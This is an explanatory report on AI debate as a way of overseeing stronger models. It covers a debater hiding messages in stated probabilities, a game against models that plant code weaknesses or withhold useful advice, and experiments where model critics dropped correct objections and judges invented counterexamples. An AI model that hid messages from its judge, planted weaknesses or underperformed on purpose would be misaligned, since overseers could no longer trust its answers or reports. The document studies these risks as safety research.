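A debater can exploit this freedom within the debate itself. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies the doubly-efficient protocol in which Alice states the probability that a person would answer "yes" at each step. Because the judge tolerates small errors in these probabilities, Alice can adjust them slightly to convey something unrelated to the question.

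For example, suppose people are evenly split on a million of the steps, and Alice states the probability of "yes" as 50.1% each time to signal one message or 49.9% to signal another. The protocol draws each answer with the probability she states, so the transcript will contain about 501,000 or 499,000 "yes" answers. Chance typically moves the total by about 500, so a reader who knows the code can identify the message about 98% of the time. The shift is within the 1/600 that the judge tolerates when K is 1, and it hardly affects who wins.

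Holland and colleagues show that the information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even when each round reveals very little. As a partial remedy, they have Bob look for persistent deviations over a window of several rounds, which makes more work for the judge. The remedy limits this way of sending a message but doesn't guarantee that the transcript contains no others.

### A game to make the proposer choose at random

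*Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) calls the general difficulty the exploitable search problem. Its example is an AI system that gives researchers sound advice about which experiments to run but consistently fails to mention things they have overlooked.

If Alice chose at random among all good answers, her choice couldn't serve a hidden purpose. Training methods that reward variety aim at this, but finding the ideal random strategy is probably intractable. A model that falls short of it can still produce plenty of variety through changes that don't matter, such as renaming the variables in a program. Another method computes a code from each answer's text and accepts only answers whose code matches one chosen at random. Each extra bit in the code halves the number of acceptable answers. But a long program may contain thousands of bits of free choice, so removing that freedom would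 take a code about as long, and nobody has an efficient way to find an answer that matches one.

Pfau and Irving propose a game instead:

1. Bob reads the task and secretly chooses a classifier that labels some possible answers "evil".
2. Alice gives an answer without seeing the classifier.
3. If the classifier doesn't label her answer evil, she wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins if he can produce an answer that scores about as well and isn't labelled evil. Otherwise, Alice wins.

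The label "evil" needn't have anything to do with real harm. Suppose four programs score equally well and Alice always chooses the first, because it contains a weakness she can use later. Bob can label that program evil, offer another one and win every time. Alice's best strategy is to choose all four equally often. Bob's best strategy is to accept one program at random and label the other three evil, so Alice wins a quarter of the games whichever program she chooses. Pfau and Irving argue that with unlimited computing power these strategies are the only equilibrium.

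Their initial goal is to make at least half of Alice's answers good. To do this, they use the symmetric solutions assumption, which is that every bad answer has a good answer near it with a similar score. For example, a program with a hidden weakness might have a near-identical version without it.

But the assumption as stated doesn't guarantee that half the answers are good. Suppose there is one secure program and 99 versions of it, each with a different weakness. Every bad program has a good one nearby, but they all share the same one, so a random choice is bad 99% of the time. To guarantee that half the answers are good, each bad answer needs its own good partner.

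In practice, Pfau and Irving would have Bob define his classifier with a short prompt. An answer counts as evil if a language model assigns it a lower probability with the prompt than without it. A short prompt can specify that a program uses a certain library, but not an arbitrary renaming of all its variables. Alice would therefore only have to vary the features that short prompts can describe. This could make training much faster if short prompts can describe everything relevant to safety.

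### Criticism of the game

A commenter objected that the game might make a harmless Alice worse. If Bob can ask for secure code, he can also ask for code with a weakness, and the classifier would then label secure programs evil. To be safe against both prompts, Alice would have to write insecure code about half the time, even if she would otherwise never do so. The commenter saw no way to reduce the share of bad answers from half to almost none.

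The authors replied that they expect most high-scoring answers to be good, so Alice would rarely do harm if she chose among them at random. The commenter answered that this assumes complete randomness, which short prompts were meant to make unnecessary. The authors agreed that restricting Bob to short prompts makes a significant difference.

They also argued that most prompts have nothing to do with safety, so Bob would rarely have a reason to ask a harmless Alice for insecure code. If Alice favoured a hidden goal, Bob could accept only answers that didn't serve it. She might still give some bad answers, but would find it hard to serve the same goal across many tasks. The authors conceded that keeping the total number of bad answers very low requires a much stronger assumption, which they doubted would hold for hidden weaknesses in code. A town that prints a single plan would need that stronger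 assumption, because its plan could be harmful even if Alice were stopped from favouring the same goal in other towns.

Another objection was that Pfau and Irving's research example shows a model underperforming. Advice that mentioned the overlooked problem would be better, so a debate could reward it as long as people recognised the problem once somebody pointed it out. Pfau and Irving replied that it may be easy for a model to find a harmful answer but hard to find the explanation of what is wrong with it. A series of harmless-looking answers might also prepare for a later harm that nobody could detect from any single answer.

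The commenter preferred to keep the AI system close to human behaviour. A person takes over part-way through some of the system's answers and continues them as effectively and safely as possible. A second model learns to imitate these continuations, and training penalises the system for departing from what the imitator would do. This discourages actions that would be very unusual for a person, whereas the game only spreads out the system's choices.

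The authors thought staying close to human behaviour would also be worthwhile, but they worried that this version might limit a system to human ability. It also needs a continuing supply of human work, and they didn't want to assume that supply would be available for systems capable of automating AI research. They said they could imagine preferring this version if enough capable people were cheaply available.

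They suggested testing their method by training a model to write code with security weaknesses, then training it on the game. If the model soon went back to producing weaknesses at the normal rate, they would be fairly confident that the method was useful.

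## Experiments on judges who are shown an objection

Programming contests have the same kind of requirement as the manufacturer. A program must give the right output on every permitted input, so one failing input shows that it's wrong. Contest organisers also keep hidden tests, so experimenters can check a judge's verdict against whether the program passes them. This makes code well suited to testing whether a limited judge does better after seeing an objection.

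Many other test questions are not existential-universal. In ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Only one output grid is right, so anyone who has it can check an answer with one comparison. A grade-school maths problem likewise has one right number. A critic can still find mistakes in such answers, but doesn't have to search a huge set of cases for one where the answer fails.

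Experiments with code test only the "for all" half of an ∃∀ question, because a contest problem normally has a solution and the judge only has to decide whether one given program is right. Hidden tests also cover only some inputs, so a program that fails only on an untested input counts as correct.

### From pixels to written critiques

Irving and colleagues also ran their 2018 experiment on handwritten digits with four pixels instead of six. The judge named the right digit 48.2% of the time from four random pixels. The honest program won on 85.2% of the images when the liar had to commit to one false digit, and on 59.7% when it didn't. Requiring the liar to commit therefore raised the honest program's win rate by about 25 percentage points with four pixels, compared with about 15 with six.

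In the six-pixel version with commitment, the lies that worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think the rules probably caused this, because players could reveal only pixels that contained ink. If the lie was that a 5 was an 8, the honest program could see the counterexample, an empty spot where an 8 has a stroke, but the rules did not let it reveal that spot.

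In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) review research on objections written by language models. Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that critiques written by models help people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes describe problems that don't exist. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models write better critiques but give answers that are harder to criticise.

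Experiments with full debates gave mixed results. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges answer questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. But this advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too, so part of it may come from debaters quoting useful lines. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found weak effects or none when a weak judge could see all the information. Some studies also made debate look better by comparing it with an adviser who was randomly assigned an answer to defend, which was wrong half the time.

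### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues tried to avoid both problems. Their judge saw the whole task and the proposed answer, and the adviser in the comparison defended an answer it had chosen itself. They used 976 contest problems and the 120 puzzles in ARC-AGI-2's evaluation set. Every judge was a language model paired with a stronger model.

In a debate, the stronger model first wrote an answer. A second copy of the model, the critic, read it and said whether it agreed. Both copies then gave two rounds of speeches, and the judge decided whether the answer was right. In the comparison, called consultancy, the first copy defended its answer with no critic. Two other versions left out the speeches, so the judge saw either the answer alone or the answer with the critic's first statement.

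The critic's role was similar to Bob's, but Bob must attack every plan, whereas the critic could agree and was told that both sides could win. Nobody trained the models to play this game.

Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1. Suppose a is the number of programs a judge calls wrong, b the number that really are wrong, and c the number in both groups. The F1 score for "wrong" is then 2c / (a + b). Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the corresponding score for "correct". If 75 of 100 programs are correct, a judge who accepts everything is right 75% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 43%, because the F1 score for "wrong" is zero.

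Table 14: five pairs of models

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater's own solve rate | Judge's own solve rate | Gain from debate over consultancy | Critic's lead over the judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 | +19 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 | +16 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 | +12 |
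| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 | −6 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 | +1 |

The last two columns are in macro-F1 points. The critic's lead is approximate, calculated from the error counts that Elasky and colleagues publish.

Debate helped in three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two, though a gain of up to about three to five points could have gone undetected there. The puzzle results are less precise because there were only 120 puzzles. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini, for example, runs from 6 to 23 points.

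The improvement came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. In the first pairing, the judge accepted about 61% of the wrong programs after consultancy and still accepted about 33% after debate. Elasky and colleagues tried adding a second independent consultant in two code pairings, to match the extra computing that debate uses. This didn't close the gap between consultancy and debate in either pairing.

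### A critic who knows more than the judge

In every pairing, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them. This didn't predict where debate would help, because it was also true of the two pairings without a gain. The gains tracked how much better the critic's verdicts were than those of a judge who saw only the answer (Table 14, last column). Elasky and colleagues call the gpt-oss critic's lead over that judge "slightly negative", but by their counts the critic was about six points behind.

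These counts also show how often an objector misses a flaw. The critic in the first pairing missed about 27% of the wrong programs. When it agreed that a program was right, the chance that the program was right rose from 74% to 91%. The gpt-oss critic missed more than half of the wrong programs, and its agreement raised the chance only from 68% to 79%.

In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's score after seeing the critic was within three points of the critic's own. An experimenter could therefore have got labels about as good by asking the critic alone. Elasky and colleagues argue that these judges checked what the critic said rather than just copying it. To measure this, they had a Claude Opus model read transcripts and record whether the judge had done its own work, such as tracing the program on an input.

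Table 15: share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking

| Pairing | Consultancy | Answer alone | Full debate | Answer and critic's first statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 99% | 94% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 88% | 78% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 82% | 67% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 67% | 61% | 53% | 25% |

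The last two judges checked less once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs both a critic better than the judge and a judge who checks the critic's claims. But both conditions were missing in the two failures, so we can't tell from five pairings whether each is necessary. The gpt-oss judge's accuracy hardly changed when its rate of checking fell from 82% to 31%, which suggests much of the recorded checking wasn't improving its verdicts.

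### Two programs and their transcripts

Elasky and colleagues describe one code debate that worked and one that failed. They also print the transcripts, which contradict important parts of both descriptions.

In the first problem, the program gets two numbers, n and s, and must build a tree of n points. One point is the root, and every other point hangs from a parent. The size of a point's subtree is the number of points in it, including the point itself and everything below it. The sizes of all the subtrees must add up to s, and the program must print "No" if this is impossible. For n = 3 there are only two shapes:

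- A chain gives 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.
- A root with two children gives 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

So s = 3 is impossible. In general the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejected s as too small only if s was less than n. For n = 3 and s = 3, the program printed "Yes" and a tree with sum 5.

When shown only the program, the judge traced the three sample inputs and an easy extra case, then accepted the program. After the debate, the judge traced n = 3 and s = 3 and rejected it. According to Elasky and colleagues, the critic's argument from the lower bound gave the judge something to check.

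In the transcript, however, the critic defended the program. Partway through its first speech, it worked out the bound 2n − 1 and found that the program would wrongly accept n = 2 and s = 2. It then referred to an instruction not to change its position, and argued that the program was correct. The speech still contained this working, so the judge may have taken the bound from it. The judge chose its own failing input and marked both the program and the critic wrong.

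A critic had found a counterexample but argued against it because the rules required the critic to defend its first opinion. The two-move game fixes Alice's answer, but Bob has no earlier opinion to defend. Similarly, in the puzzle debate that Elasky and colleagues present as a success, the critic noticed that the proposed grid contained the input twice, but dropped this objection and endorsed the wrong grid. The judge returned to the objection, checked it against the examples and rejected the grid.

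The second problem is to find the smallest number of points to block on a square grid so that no path of unit steps leads from a point within distance n of the centre to a point farther away. The correct answers for n = 1, 2 and 3 are 4, 8 and 16. The proposer's program gets these right by rounding n up to a power of two and multiplying by four, but for n = 4 it prints 16 when the correct answer is 20.

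The judge had good reason to dismiss the critic's objections. The critic attacked a program that prints 4 × n, and raised n = 3 and n = 0 as counterexamples, but the program in the transcript gets both right. It contains a line that handles n = 0 and prints 1, the correct answer. Elasky and colleagues write instead that the program printed 4 for n = 0, and that the judge ignored the critic's correct objection and invented the line that handles this case.

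The judge still reached the wrong verdict, because it took the expected answers from the proposer's own formula. The judge's table gives 64 as the expected answer for n = 10, but the right answer is 56. The critic had accepted the same formula, and nobody tried n = 4. The critic correctly said that the program was wrong, but under the rules of the two-move game it would have deserved to lose, because it never named an input on which the program fails.

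The critic's first statement in this debate was just "DISAGREE", with no reason. If other gpt-oss critics were as brief, the 16% in Table 15 may partly reflect judges who had nothing to check. The descriptions of the debates and the checking rates both draw on the same model-written reviews, which nobody had yet compared with human readings. The gains in Table 14 were measured by comparing verdicts with hidden tests and target grids, so they don't depend on those reviews.

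### Objections to correct programs

The judges couldn't run the programs and had to trace them in words, so a false objection could convince them. About 15% of the programs the critic objected to were correct in the first pairing, and about 33% were correct in the pairing with the weakest judge. In one example from Elasky and colleagues, the critic left out a line that updates a counter and concluded that a correct program printed −1. It repeated the same trace after the proposer pointed out the omission.

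Critics rarely made false objections to the puzzle answers, rejecting a correct grid in less than 2% of all debates. Elasky and colleagues suggest that an invented rule is hard to defend against several worked examples, whereas an invented trace looks plausible to anyone who isn't running the program. For contest code, a simple remedy is to run the program on the input the critic names. The judge would then only have to work out the correct output.

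Judges also invented counterexamples. In another debate, both sides correctly described how a program worked, but the judge claimed that it overwrote the last item of a list. According to Elasky and colleagues, the line of code just above prevented this. They suspected that the judge's instructions contributed to the error. The instructions required a concrete failing input before the judge rejected a program. That is the right standard of proof for a "for all" claim, but it seemed to encourage judges to make up failing inputs when combined with an order to distrust the proposer. The instructions also told the judge not to reject a program because of "contrived corner cases", which allows some of the rare failures that a claim about every input is supposed to rule out.

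Elasky and colleagues therefore repeated the verdicts for the first pairing with simpler instructions, and with a judge as large as the debaters.

Table 16: the first pairing with other judges and instructions

| Judge | Instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
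| Qwen3.5-122B | simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

Scores and gains are in points of macro-F1, and the gains come from unrounded scores. The last gain is too small to distinguish from chance. The debate score stays at about 84 in every row, close to the critic's own score of about 86, so the gains differ mainly because the judge's score without the critic changes. About half of the original 14-point gain disappeared when the judge got simpler instructions, so Elasky and colleagues regard 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate. However, the simpler instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores.

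### Why rebuttals made no difference

In the three pairings where debate helped, debates that stopped after the critic's first statement led to the same verdict as full debates 94% to 99% of the time. The short debates also used fewer tokens (pieces of text a model reads or writes). In the first pairing, they used about 31,000 per problem, compared with 60,000 for full debates.

This fits the two-move analysis, in which no rebuttal can change the verdict once Bob has named a concrete input. Elasky and colleagues warn that rebuttals might still be useful in training, but they didn't test this.

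In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) likewise found that two-turn and four-turn debates did about equally well on 100 grade-school maths problems. They point out that such problems may be too simple to show a difference, since in theory extra turns help only with questions higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

### Whether honesty earns a higher score

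Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to measuring debate by the judge's accuracy at all. Imagine a judge who believes whatever a model tells it. Today's models usually give the right answer to easy questions, so this judge would be very accurate without supervising anything. They propose measuring how much better an agent does by arguing for the truth:

ASD = log p_true − log p_false

The agent score difference (ASD) is log(p_true) − log(p_false), where p_true is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after hearing an agent argue for it, and p_false is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after hearing an agent argue for that one. If p_true is 0.8 and p_false is 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29 (with natural logarithms). If the ASD is zero, an agent scores as well by arguing for the false answer as by arguing for the true one.

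In one small experiment, the judge was GPT-4o-mini and only the agents had a calculator. Debate gave honesty the largest advantage. Consultancy, in which an adviser could talk with the judge, did worse than having the judge decide alone. The models that lied had been instructed to argue for a false answer, so the result may not carry over to models that have learned to deceive.

Their objection applies to the results in Table 14. Elasky and colleagues measured the accuracy of verdicts when both debaters chose their own positions and nobody had trained them to win. In the pairings where debate helped, a judge who copied the critic would have scored about as well. The experiment therefore shows that a weak judge can benefit from a better-informed critic, but not that it could resist a critic trained to mislead it.

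### When the tests are wrong

A counterexample refutes a program only if the test itself is right. In earlier experiments with BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 programming tasks, Elasky and Nakasako found that judges accepted 90% of the supposedly wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. They traced this to tasks whose tests didn't match their descriptions. For example, one task asked for a series of dates including the first and last day. From 1 to 10 January is ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, which the judge accepted and the test marked wrong.

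Elasky and colleagues then had language models review every task, with people handling ambiguous cases. The first pass flagged problems in 646 tasks, or 57%. The most common problem was a description that reasonable people could read in two ways. They eventually changed 768 tasks and excluded four. In terms of the town example, these were errors in H, which better debaters would not have fixed.

### Claims that nothing does better

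No judge in these experiments had to decide whether a suitable answer exists, so the experiments did not test the case where the true answer is "no" and every proposed answer needs its own objection. Some pilot debates about mathematics came closer, because a claim about a maximum has the ∃∀ form (there is an x such that no y does better).

In one of these debates, the proposer claimed that a certain ratio is largest for a sequence that falls by the same amount at each step. The critic listed this as a claim about all sequences, accepted it after a short plausibility argument and went on to the arithmetic. The final number was right, so a grader who looked only at the answer would have counted the debate as a success, although nobody had checked whether another sequence does better. In another debate, the critic confirmed the arithmetic and then endorsed a wrong maximum.

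Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, report that models still reached right answers through steps that made no sense when given olympiad problems released in the previous few months, which they were unlikely to have memorised. A critic could therefore refute a step without showing that the answer was wrong. The researchers plan to grade the steps as well as the answer, using a list of specific points that a judge can check one at a time.
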